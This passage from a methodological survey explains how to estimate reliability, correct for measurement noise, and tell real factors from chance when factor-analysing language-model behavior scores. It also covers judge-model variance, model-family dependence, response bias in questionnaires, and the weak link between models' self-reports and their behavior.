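The second term does not contain n_i. It represents judges' differing opinions of particular models, such as one judge's preference for long answers and another's for short ones. With a single judge, adding items therefore raises reliability only toward

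σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_model×judge)

*Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates this limit from the scores that nine judge models gave to 42 systems (14 models, each in three prompt configurations). On MT-Bench, one judge scoring 30 items gave a reliability of 0.46, and unlimited items would have raised it to only 0.60. The nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the limit was 0.798, and reaching a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items would still have taken five of them.

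Both limits have wide margins of error because the variance between systems is estimated from only 42 systems. In one of the paper's analyses, the 95% interval for the lower limit runs from 0.46 to 0.72. The limit also depends on how the judges score. It rose from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data when judges used the scoring instructions and scale designed for MT-Bench. It reached 0.99 when judges instead chose the better of two answers, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

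A researcher who repeated the runs with only one judge would not notice this limit. Any bias the judge had for or against particular models would recur in every run, so the estimated reliability could approach 1 even if another judge would have ranked the models differently.

### Problems with correcting for noise

Spearman proposed a correction that reverses attenuation:

r_corrected = r_observed / √(ρ_j ρ_k)

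The corresponding correction for a factor divides its share of total variance by the average reliability, which gives its share of the reliable variance. In the ten-behavior example, 24% divided by 0.4 gives the correct 60%. With real data the result can be much less accurate, particularly when reliabilities are low.

Corrected correlations can exceed 1, which is impossible for true correlations. Rouder and colleagues simulated tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and obtained corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72, about 10% of them above 1. Li and Ni found the same problem in real data. They correlated two measures of how difficult training images are for a neural network, separately within each of 100 image classes, and estimated reliability from two training runs. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 classes. Some reliability estimates were close to zero, and dividing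 by a number near zero can greatly magnify a small sampling error.

The correction is more uncertain when there are few models. With 30 models and the single-run caution scores, the expected correlation between two behaviors is 0.24, with a standard error of about 0.18. Correction raises the estimate to 0.60 and the standard error to 0.44, even if the researcher knows the reliabilities exactly. Averaging five runs before correcting also gives 0.60, but with a standard error of 0.19. A factor analysis uses many correlations, so its overall percentage of variance explained should be somewhat more stable than any single correlation. But the correlations all come from the same 30 models, so their errors will not fully cancel out.

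The reliabilities are usually estimates too. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives a standard error that accounts for this. In one example, two five-item questionnaires with reliabilities of 0.5 correlate at 0.6 among 100 people, so the corrected correlation is 1.2. A common method that treats the reliabilities as exact gives a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1, cut off at 1, while Moss's interval starts at 0.84.

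Li and Ni suggest correcting a correlation for measurement noise only when both measures' reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals. In simulations with 50 units (here, language models), three repetitions and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time and was about as accurate as no correction. With 500 units, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. Behavioral studies often include fewer than 100 models, so reducing noise before the analysis is usually safer than correcting for it afterwards.

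The formula also assumes that errors on different behaviors are unrelated. If a researcher grades one agent transcript for both caution and honesty, an early misunderstanding in that run could lower both scores. The shared error would look like a common tendency, and correction would inflate the correlation further. In Li and Ni's data, the errors of two difficulty measures from the same training run correlated at 0.28, and in their simulations an error correlation of 0.3 added 0.15 to the estimate.

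One solution is to take the two measures from different runs. With 50,000 images and separate training runs, the observed correlation was 0.64 and the corrected correlation was 0.88, close to the 0.93 from another method. For language models, a researcher could take caution scores from one set of runs and honesty scores from another. A judge that favors the same models every time would still bias both scores, so a different judge should score each behavior.

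### When the percentage stays low

If a factor still explains little of the variance after a trustworthy correction for measurement noise, most of the reliable variance lies outside that factor. It may be specific to single behaviors or come from other factors that several behaviors share. For example, Zhao and colleagues' two functional factors explained only 17% of the variance in how often models executed an action right after planning. That feature had an intraclass correlation of 0.11 and about 350 trajectories per model, which gives a reliability of about 0.98 under the Spearman–Brown formula. Roughly 80% of the variance is therefore reliable but unrelated to either factor. This calculation treats trajectories as independent repetitions, but each model worked on a limited set of tasks, so some of the 80% may reflect how models handled those tasks.

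Correcting for noise also changes little in CogBattery, where dividing the first component's 39% by a reliability of 0.87 gives only 45%. But high reliability rules out only noise from sources that varied between repetitions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs of a questionnaire. Randomness in text generation can have had little effect on those scores, but Contreras notes that the result covers the same 25 models and does not show that the factors would reappear in others. Stable differences can also come from the prompt. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 56% of the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from differences between prompt configurations of the same model. Treating models as the objects of measurement, with configurations as a source of error,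 lowered the single-judge limit from 0.60 to 0.40.

Sometimes the data cannot show whether a low correlation reflects noise or separate tendencies. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have one general ability to suppress automatic responses or several unrelated ones. Rouder and colleagues reanalyzed four tasks from a large study that had concluded there is no single ability. They used a statistical model that separates trial noise from differences between people. For one pair of tasks, the 95% interval for the true correlation ran from −0.27 to 0.39, and most of the other intervals were also too wide for a firm conclusion.

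## Telling a weak factor from chance

In *A Meta-Analysis of Variance Accounted for and Factor Loadings*, Peterson (2000) collected 803 factor analyses, in which the factors explained 56.6% of the variance on average. Factors from random data with the same general structure explained 50.2%. The average loading, ignoring signs, was 0.32 in the real data and 0.21 in the random data.

These averages make a figure such as 57% hard to interpret by itself, though they don't mean that most of the 803 analyses found only noise. Johnstone describes the percentage of total variance as one standard way to decide how many components to keep. But to judge whether a percentage exceeds what chance would produce, a researcher has to know what random data give for the same number of models, behaviors and retained factors.

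### How random data produce a high percentage

Two unrelated behaviors almost never correlate at exactly zero in a finite sample. With 24 models, these chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.21, and 37 behaviors form 666 pairs. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of behaviors with the most variance, so it picks up chance correlations that fit a common pattern.

Even if the scores contain no measurement error, 37 stable but unrelated habits will still correlate by accident across 24 models. "Noise" in this section therefore means all the variance that behaviors do not share, including reliable variance specific to one behavior. Reducing these accidental correlations requires testing more models, because repeating every test many times reduces only measurement error.

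Retaining more components raises the percentage further. In a random table of 24 models and 37 behaviors, the first three components explain roughly a third of the variance, and the first 23 always explain all of it. Kaiser's popular rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Eigenvalues of standardized data average 1, so some exceed 1 in any random sample. With 20 unrelated variables and 100 people, about nine components pass, and they explain about 64% of the variance.

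### Parallel analysis

Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to provide a baseline for each data set. The original version generates random numbers, while a popular version from 1992, by Buja and Eyuboglu, shuffles the real data:

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real table.
2. Shuffle each column separately. Every behavior keeps its own set of scores, but the scores now belong to random models.
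3. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, and repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds a chosen percentile of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled tables.
5. If it passes, compare the second eigenvalue with the second eigenvalues from the shuffled tables, and so on. Stop at the first component that fails.

The choice of percentile determines how often noise passes as a factor. Horn used the mean of the random eigenvalues, and a first component made of pure noise exceeds that mean roughly half the time. With the 95th percentile, noise passes 5% of the time. A common shortcut is to shuffle the data 19 times and require the real eigenvalue to exceed all 19 shuffled ones, because pure noise has a one in twenty chance of ranking first among 20 tables. Parallel analysis has done well in simulations. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban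 and Owen, 2017) reviews earlier studies which found that, when the method errs, it tends to keep too many factors.

For decades the method had little theory behind it. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) explains why it works by treating the data as signal plus noise. Shuffling each column separately breaks up the signal, because high scores on different behaviors no longer fall in the same rows. It leaves the noise statistically unchanged, because the noise in different columns was unrelated to begin with. The largest eigenvalue of the shuffled table therefore estimates how large an eigenvalue noise alone can produce.

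Dobriban proves that parallel analysis finds factors that are clearly above the noise if the table has many columns relative to its rows and each factor loads on more than a few of them. With few columns, the shuffled scores still contain the variance that the factor contributed, so the baseline is too high and the method can miss weak factors. It can also miss a factor that affects only one or two behaviors, because shuffling a column cannot break up a pattern confined to that column.

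Parallel analysis compares the real data with data in which the behaviors are uncorrelated. A factor can pass this test because several columns measure nearly the same thing, like the overlapping planning features in Zhao and colleagues, or because one judge model gives the same developer's models higher scores on every test.

### The largest component that noise produces

Random matrix theory can predict the baseline without any shuffling. If all the scores are independent and have the same variance, the largest eigenvalue for p behaviors and n models is close to

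(1 + √(p/n))²

when p and n are large. This value is the noise edge. Dividing it by p gives the percentage of total variance that the first component of pure noise explains, which simplifies to

(1/√n + 1/√p)²

Adding behaviors lowers the percentage of variance that the first component of pure noise explains, but only toward 1/n, where n is the number of models. With 25 models, that component explains at least 4% of the variance no matter how many behaviors the researcher adds.

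The baselines for two small studies differ by a factor of about two:

| | 24 models, 37 behaviors | 25 models, 240 items |
|---|---|---|
| p/n | 1.54 | 9.6 |
| Noise edge, as an eigenvalue | 5.0 | 16.8 |
| Noise edge, as a share of total variance | 13.6% | 7.0% |
| Eigenvalue of a component that explains 10% | 3.7 | 24 |

A component that explains 10% of the variance can be clear evidence of shared variation in one study and no evidence in another. It is well above the noise edge for the 240 items, but below the edge for the table of 37 behaviors, where it is about the size of the second component of pure noise. The first component in *Pressure Reveals Character*, which also covers 24 models and 37 behaviors, explains 60.2% of the variance, far too much to come from chance correlation among independent models.

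The edge is an approximate limit. The largest noise eigenvalue varies from sample to sample, following the Tracy–Widom distribution when p and n are large. For 24 models and 37 behaviors, the first component of pure noise explains about 12.5% of the variance on average, and more than about 14.5% in one sample in twenty. A researcher who used the edge as a cutoff would mistake noise for a factor about one time in six. Dobriban and Owen suggest keeping a factor only if its singular value (here, the square root of its eigenvalue) is at least 1.05 times as large as noise would produce, which would raise the cutoff from 13.6% to 15.0%.

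These baselines apply to components before rotation. For Zhao and colleagues' 48 linguistic features and 80 models, the noise edge is 6.6%. Their absolutist factor explains 7%, but the two figures aren't comparable because rotation had already redistributed variance among the four linguistic factors.

### How large a real factor must be

A real factor can be too weak to rise above the noise edge. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, describe what happens when a few population eigenvalues exceed 1 and all the others equal 1. The population eigenvalue, ℓ, is the one that the researcher would find with unlimited models. With p behaviors and n models, a factor separates from the noise only if

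ℓ > 1 + √(p/n)

Above this detection threshold, the sample eigenvalue is too large by a predictable amount:

ℓ_sample = ℓ + (p/n) × ℓ/(ℓ − 1)

The weights of the component are also wrong. Their agreement with the true weights is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated:

cos² = [1 − (p/n)/(ℓ − 1)²] / [1 + (p/n)/(ℓ − 1)]

Below the threshold, the cosine tends to zero and the first component carries almost no information about the factor. Donoho and colleagues state these results for tables with no more columns than rows, and *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the same formulas for any ratio of columns to rows.

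If p behaviors all have the same loading λ on one factor, then ℓ = 1 + pλ²/(1 − λ²) in units of the noise variance. The table applies the formulas to 37 behaviors, with 24 models and with 240.

| Loading | Factor's true share of total variance | First component, 24 models | Cosine | First component, 240 models | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise only) | 0% | 13.6% | 0 | 5.2% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 13.2% | 0.42 | 7.3% | 0.92 |
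| 0.3 | 9% | 16.3% | 0.79 | 11.9% | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 22.3% | 0.89 | 18.7% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 30.4% | 0.94 | 27.4% | 0.99 |

A larger study can report a lower percentage for the first component and still provide stronger evidence of a real factor. With 24 models, a real factor that explains 4% of the variance produces a first component of 13.2%. This is slightly less than pure noise would give, because the factor leaves less variance for the noise. With 240 models, the first component falls to 7.3%, but noise would give only 5.2%, so the evidence for the factor is much stronger.

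The number of models needed to detect a factor rises steeply as its loadings fall. With 37 behaviors, a factor with loadings of 0.2 reaches the detection threshold with about 16 models, while one with loadings of 0.1 reaches it with about 265. At the threshold, the factor is only beginning to separate from the noise, and its estimated loadings are nearly useless.

Donoho and colleagues also give a formula for undoing the inflation of the eigenvalue. If d is the sample eigenvalue and γ is p/n, then

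ℓ = [(d + 1 − γ) + √((d + 1 − γ)² − 4d)] / 2

In the example with 24 models and loadings of 0.3, the first component's 16.3% of the variance corresponds to a sample eigenvalue of about 6.0. The formula turns this into a population eigenvalue of about 4.0, which implies that the factor explains 8% of the variance, close to the true 9%. But the formula corrects only the component's size, so its direction is as inaccurate as before.

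A factor may therefore be detectable before its loadings are accurate enough to interpret. Dobriban and Owen use a stricter threshold, based on work by Perry and by Gavish and Donoho, which keeps a component only if including it brings the estimated signal closer to the true one. For 24 models and 37 behaviors, this raises the cutoff from 13.6% to about 18%. A first component explaining 16% of the variance would be reasonable evidence that some factor exists, but weak evidence about which behaviors belong to it.

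All these thresholds apply in the limit of large tables. With a fixed number of models and behaviors, the probability of losing the true direction rises with noise, without a sharp boundary (*Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, 2009). For a study of 24 models, the formulas are useful for planning and a quick check, but shuffling the actual data is safer for the final test because it preserves each column's distribution of scores.

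### How a strong factor can hide a weak one

Standard parallel analysis can miss a weak factor that accompanies a strong one. Suppose the first component of a table with 24 models and 37 behaviors explains 60% of the variance. Shuffling turns that 60% into noise, so the shuffled table again has a noise edge of 13.6%. In the real table, only 40% of the variance remains after the first component, and noise of that size would have an edge of about 5.4%. A second component explaining 8% could therefore be real and still fail the test.

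Dobriban calls this effect shadowing. It is likely to matter for language models, because capability can dominate a table the way overall ability dominates school tests. Dobriban and Owen reduce the problem by subtracting each accepted component from the data before computing the threshold for the next. In their simulations with two factors, the ordinary threshold missed the smaller factor once the larger one became very strong, but the version with subtraction still found it.

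Subtraction can also make the method keep far too many factors. Dobriban and Owen analyzed 9,730 genetic markers from 1,043 people in 51 populations. Parallel analysis kept 212 factors, and a version that computes the threshold from random matrix theory kept 122. With subtraction, each accepted factor lowered the threshold for the next until the method had accepted 1,042, the maximum possible. Adding the stricter threshold reduced the number to four, which is probably too few, since plots showed clusters of people in at least the first eight components. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still describes the existing versions of parallel analysis, including the one with subtraction, as sensitive to large signals.

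A researcher who already knows of a strong influence, such as capability, can remove it and run parallel analysis on what remains. The researcher should adjust the shuffled tables the same way, because removing a variable from every column also changes the correlations that arise by chance.

### When researchers can recover weak factors

A factor's loadings and the number of behaviors that measure it matter as much as the number of models. In *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (2001) explain why, building on 1991 work by MacCallum and Tucker. Under the factor model, the specific parts of different behaviors are uncorrelated in the population, but in any sample they correlate by chance. How much error this causes depends on the uniquenesses.

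When a battery has communalities of 0.75, as is typical of capability benchmarks, chance correlations between specific parts contribute only a quarter of their size to the observed correlations. With 24 models, they add an error of about 0.05 to correlations of 0.75. When the communalities are 0.25, as in the caution example, this error is about 0.16 and the true correlations are only 0.25. MacCallum and colleagues conclude that fairly small samples allow good recovery when communalities are high, but that low communalities can require extremely large samples, especially when few variables measure each factor. They reject rules of thumb that set one minimum sample size for every study.

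Real data also depart from the factor model in ways that a larger sample cannot fix. Many minor factors may each influence a few behaviors slightly, or a factor may affect some models more strongly than others. MacCallum and Tucker called such departures model error. MacCallum and colleagues added large numbers of minor factors to simulated data, using a method that Tucker, Koopman and Linn had developed in *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* to make such data more realistic. On average, this model error did not worsen the match between the major factors in a sample and those in the population, but sampling error did. The major factors can therefore be recovered well even when the model's fit is mediocre. However, when there is model error, no single set of loadings is the true one, because different estimation methods converge on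 different loadings.

The choice of method matters more for weak factors. In Briggs and MacCallum's 2003 simulations with relatively weak factors and a moderate amount of error, maximum likelihood often failed to recover the weak factor when least squares succeeded. Maximum likelihood assumes that the model is exactly true apart from sampling error, and it gives more weight to fitting the behaviors with high communalities. Least squares weights all correlations equally, so the small correlations due to a weak factor have more influence on the result. Principal axis factoring aims for the same solution as least squares and is also practical when behaviors outnumber models, which standard maximum likelihood programs generally cannot handle.

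Adding behaviors can make a weak factor easier to tell from chance even if the factor's share of the variance falls. *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings* (Bai and Ng, 2023) covers factors whose sum of squared loadings grows in proportion to p^α as the number of variables p increases. If α is 1, the factor keeps the same share of total variance. If α is 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 behaviors could raise the sum of squared loadings from 10 to 100 while the factor's share falls from 10% to 1%.

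Bai and Ng prove that principal components still recover the factors for any α above 0, provided that p^(1 − α)/n approaches zero. With α at 0.5, the number of models has to grow faster than the square root of the number of behaviors. In the cosine formula above, (p/n)/(ℓ − 1) also becomes p^(1 − α)/n if ℓ − 1 grows like p^α. A factor's share of the total variance can therefore approach 0% while its estimate keeps improving. The usual formulas for standard errors require α above 0.5.

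At α = 0 the sum of squared loadings stops growing, and principal components no longer recover the factor reliably. This would happen if a factor affected five behaviors and the researcher kept adding behaviors it didn't affect. The remedy is to add more behaviors that the factor should affect. The researcher cannot determine α from one table of scores, because α describes how the loadings would change as more behaviors were added.

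### Whether minor factors deserve interpretation

With enough models, almost any departure from independence becomes statistically significant. If the 4,395 models in Kearns's table of 19 tasks were independent, a factor that explained just 0.35% of the total variance would be at the detection threshold. The number of significant factors therefore depends partly on how many models a researcher tested.

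Many psychometricians interpret only the major factors. According to *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, Cattell and MacCallum both held that any data set has more underlying factors than measured variables, but they were willing to estimate only the major ones. MacCallum and colleagues regard a factor solution as a parsimonious approximation that cannot describe every influence. Under this view, a statistically significant minor factor may be real but not worth naming.

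Researchers in other fields have good reasons to care about small factors. Dobriban and Owen observe that the largest factor is often already familiar, such as the tendency of stocks to rise and fall together, so the smaller ones may be more interesting. Gersing, Barigozzi and colleagues (2026), in *The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models*, find that weak factors explain roughly 10% of the variance in US unemployment and consumer price inflation, but less than 2% in industrial production. Ignoring weak factors can distort estimates of how an economic shock spreads. Ordinary principal components cannot recover these factors, even if researchers retain extra components. Gersing and colleagues recover them using relationships between variables at different points in time, which a single table of model scores does not contain.

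The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses. A summary of how models differ can leave out a factor that explains 2% of the variance, but a developer investigating one dangerous behavior should include that factor if it accounts for much of the behavior. In either case, statistical significance is not enough to justify naming a factor, because the name depends on the loadings. At a cosine of 0.42, the behaviors with the highest estimated loadings could be quite different in another sample of models. A researcher should check that the loadings recur in separate models before interpreting them.

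### Models from the same family

The baselines so far assume that each model is an independent observation. Models from one family often share a base model, training data and methods, so they tend to resemble one another in ways unrelated to a common factor. A table with several models from the same family therefore contains fewer independent observations than rows, and chance can produce larger components than the usual formula predicts.

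Suppose 24 models come from six families of four, and researchers test 37 behaviors that are unrelated in the population. If models within a family are no more alike than models from different families, the noise edge is 13.6%. If scores within a family correlate at 0.5, the edge rises to about 22%. If the members of each family behave identically, the table has only six distinct rows, and the edge is 33%.

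Ordinary column shuffling would still give about 14% in all three cases, because it breaks up the families along with the correlations between behaviors. A first component of 20% would easily pass this test, even though that size is unremarkable when family resemblance is 0.5. Dobriban's proof doesn't cover this situation because it assumes that the noise in different rows is independent.

The assumption of independent noise can fail badly in real data. Yeo and Papanicolaou (2017), in *Random Matrix Approach to Estimation of High-Dimensional Factor Models*, removed principal components from the daily returns of 400 stocks over 1,000 days. The remaining eigenvalues did not follow the distribution for independent noise, however many components they removed. In simulated data with three factors, removing three components was enough to make the remaining eigenvalues fit that distribution. They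 therefore model the noise as correlated over time and estimate that correlation together with the number of factors. For language models, the corresponding correlation is between models in the same family.

Researchers can adapt the shuffling in several ways:

- **Shuffling whole families.** For each behavior separately, all four scores from one family move together to the rows of another. This preserves the resemblance within families and breaks the link between behaviors. The order within each family should also be random. If every family ran from its smallest model to its largest, a shared effect of size would survive the shuffling.
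- **Flipping signs by family.** When families differ in size, the researcher can subtract each behavior's average and then multiply all of a family's scores on that behavior by +1 or −1 at random. This works best if scores are spread roughly symmetrically around the average.
- **Using one model per family.** The researcher draws one model from each family, runs ordinary parallel analysis, and repeats this with other draws. The method is simple but discards most of the data. With six families, only a very strong factor could pass.

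Dobriban notes that allowing for more general kinds of noise restricts the shuffling to fewer permutations, which may not be enough to break up the signal. With only a handful of families, a weak factor may be impossible to distinguish from similarities within families, and adding more versions of the same models will not help much. Twenty-four models from 20 developers would be far more informative than 24 from six.

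To check whether the loadings are stable, researchers can resample whole model families with replacement, repeat the factor analysis on each sample, and compare the loadings using Tucker's congruence coefficient. The eigenvalues from these samples are a poor baseline because duplicated families inflate them. Researchers can also leave out one family at a time. If a caution factor disappears without one developer's models, it mainly describes how that developer differs from the others.

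## Large factors that do not describe behavior

A factor can explain most of the variance in a table and pass every test against chance, yet have little to do with the behavior it is named after. Anything that raises or lowers many of a model's scores together produces common variance. On a questionnaire, a habit of choosing high numbers is enough. When a judge model grades the answers, its preferences, the length of the answers, or the general capability of the models can have the same effect.

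### Separating a trait from response bias

Suppose a questionnaire on caution contains the statements "I ask before deleting files" and "I delete files without asking". A cautious model should agree with the first, which is forward-worded, and disagree with the second, which is reverse-worded. A model that agrees with both shows a response bias, a tendency to favor one end of the scale or one labeled option regardless of the item's content. If the questionnaire had only forward-worded items, this model would look very cautious.

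In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) use the two kinds of items to measure the bias. They describe the answer of model i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + e_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the model's trait and b_i is its response bias. The sign k_j is +1 for forward-worded items and −1 for reverse-worded ones. The last term is noise, which largely averages out over many items. A model's average answers to the two sets of items are then

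forward average = θ_i + b_i

reverse average = 2m − θ_i + b_i

A stronger trait raises the first average and lowers the second, whereas a stronger bias raises both. If trait and bias are unrelated across models, the two averages have a covariance of σ²_bias − σ²_trait, and each has a variance of σ²_bias + σ²_trait. Their correlation across models is therefore

r = (σ²_bias − σ²_trait) / (σ²_bias + σ²_trait)

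Adding 1 to both sides and dividing by 2 gives the bias's share of the variance:

(1 + r)/2 = σ²_bias / (σ²_bias + σ²_trait)

The share is 0% if r is −1, 50% if r is 0, and 100% if r is 1.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Neuroticism had 33 forward-worded items, such as "I worry about things", and 27 reverse-worded ones, such as "I keep my cool". People's average ratings on the two sets correlated at −0.82, so bias toward high or low ratings regardless of content accounted for (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% of the variance. Models' averages correlated at +0.68, meaning that models that gave higher ratings to worrying also tended to give higher ratings to keeping their cool. Bias therefore accounted for (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% of the variance among models. Across all five traits, it accounted for 81–90% of the variance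 among models and 9–16% among people.

Noise left in the averages cannot explain this contrast, because noise pulls r toward zero and both shares toward 50%. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item, but they do not explain the contrast either. Without them, the correlations still ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, which corresponds to bias shares of 78–87%.

The 84% is a ratio, however, so it can be high because models have strong biases or because they hardly differ in the trait. It also depends on the models tested. Of the 56, 46 were open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models were less biased than these. They were as biased as the median person on Agreeableness and Conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on Openness and Extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate their bias share separately.

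### How response bias becomes a large factor

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 instruments on risk-taking, for a total of 29. Some were behavioral tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, in which a model might favor option B regardless of which option is riskier. For each instrument, the researchers reverse-scored the reverse-worded items and computed the average correlation between items.

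On instruments with few or no reverse-worded items, the average correlation between items was 0.61. If all the correlations were equal, a single factor would explain 61% of the total variance. Cronbach's alpha, a common estimate of a composite score's reliability, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally read as evidence of a coherent trait. On instruments with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-worded items, the average correlation was close to zero. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between this average and the proportion of reverse-worded items was −0.95, compared with −0.41 among people. It ranged from −0.83 to −0.95 across all ten combinations of prompting methods.

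The response model predicts this decline. After reverse scoring, a bias toward high numbers raises scores on forward-worded items and lowers scores on reverse-worded ones. It therefore increases the correlation between items worded in the same direction and reduces the correlation between items worded in opposite directions. In a balanced instrument these effects nearly cancel out, leaving mainly the effect of the trait.

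The same cancellation reduces bias in a composite score. If a researcher scored only the 33 forward-worded Neuroticism items, bias would make up 84% of the reliable variance in the models' scores. With all 60 items, the score contains the full trait but only (33 − 27)/60, or a tenth, of the bias, so bias makes up about 5% of the reliable variance.

Factor analysis can pick up response bias even when a questionnaire is balanced, because it extracts any pattern of shared variation. Suppose half of each item's variance is noise and bias accounts for 84% of the rest. Bias then explains 42% of the total variance and the trait explains 8%, so the largest factor is the bias. A researcher can recognize it from its loadings because, after reverse scoring, the forward-worded items load in one direction and the reverse-worded items in the other. Rotation can hide this pattern by producing a separate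 factor for each type of wording.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, found a large factor that did not describe behavior. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire about 400 times each and analyzed each model separately. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-worded items, whatever trait the items were about. Composite scores would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4's scores for honesty and humility correlated negatively with its scores for traits such as psychopathy on a second questionnaire, as they do in people, even though its answers to that questionnaire did not share enough variance to justify a factor analysis.

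### Stable self-descriptions and weak links to behavior

Questionnaires for people contain items such as "I like to go to parties", which make little sense for a language model. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. The factor analysis covered the 240 items that used a five-point agreement scale.

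Contreras retained five factors, named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Together they explain only 31.2% of the total variance, and each explains 4.9% to 8.0%. The factors are nevertheless highly stable. Tucker's congruence coefficient between the first 15 runs and the last 15 was at least 0.957 for every factor, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93.

Both halves cover the same 25 models, so leaving out one developer at a time is a harder test. Across these analyses, the median congruence of the least stable factor was 0.981, although the verbosity factor's congruence fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

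To compare the self-descriptions with behavior, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday prompts five times, producing 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of them for the same five qualities, and three judge models rated all 2,500.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | 95% interval | Human and judge ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
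| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.18 | 0.51 | |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, compared with 0.51 between human and judge ratings. The low figure therefore can't be due only to people failing to tell the models apart. Guardedness is the clearest example because human raters judged it more reliably than any other quality. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as nearly two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

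Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation that rises from 0.40 to 0.71 after correction for measurement noise, while the other four remain between −0.18 and 0.26. But self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote, and somewhat more strongly, at 0.35, with how often it offered further help. Contreras suggests that the self-reports reflect unrequested elaboration more than length.

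With 25 models, none of the five correlations is precise. The interval for verbosity includes zero, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The intervals for responsiveness and boldness are also wide enough to include a moderate relationship. The evidence against a moderate relationship is stronger for the average, whose interval ends at 0.18, and for guardedness, whose interval ends at 0.16. All the results depend on 20 prompts, and a wider range of situations could reveal tendencies that these did not.

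Scores also depended on the question format. The questionnaire had 240 statements for models to rate and 60 scenarios in which they chose among four responses. The two formats were meant to measure the same tendencies, but their scores correlated at −0.07 on average. The five factors may therefore describe how models rate statements about themselves more than how they describe themselves in general.

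### Specific questions in a shared conversation

Broad personality traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore argue that earlier studies may have missed a real link between models' answers and their behavior because the questions were too general and were asked separately from the behavior. They tested 11 models on four tasks using the theory of planned behavior, which predicts an action from a person's intentions and attitudes toward that specific action. They asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in the game it was about to play, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

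When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average across three of the tasks. This is within the range of typical results for people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues then moved the questions and the task into separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
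|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The link between self-reports and behavior disappeared for sycophancy, apparently because answering the questions had changed the behavior. A model's sycophancy in one type of session was unrelated to its sycophancy in the other (correlation −0.02), although its self-reports were fairly consistent. The link for honesty largely remained. Pooled over the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation. Detailed personas made the models' self-reports more stable but did not restore the link for any of the other nine.

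The average of 0.40 excludes the implicit bias task, and including it lowers the average to 0.25. On that task, a model gave more stereotyped answers in settings where it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same reversal. Even so, a developer who took the self-reports at face value would wrongly conclude that the model was less biased in those settings.

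These results conflict less with Contreras's than the correlations suggest. Kocielnik and colleagues calculated correlations within each model, across about 54 observations with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts. These correlations show whether a setting that changes a model's stated intentions also changes its actions. Contreras compared different models and asked every question in a fresh conversation. A model's self-report can therefore predict how its own behavior shifts within a conversation without showing whether it is more cautious than other models. Putting the questionnaire and the task in one conversation can also create common variance, because the earlier answers can influence the later behavior.

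### Shared judges and answer length

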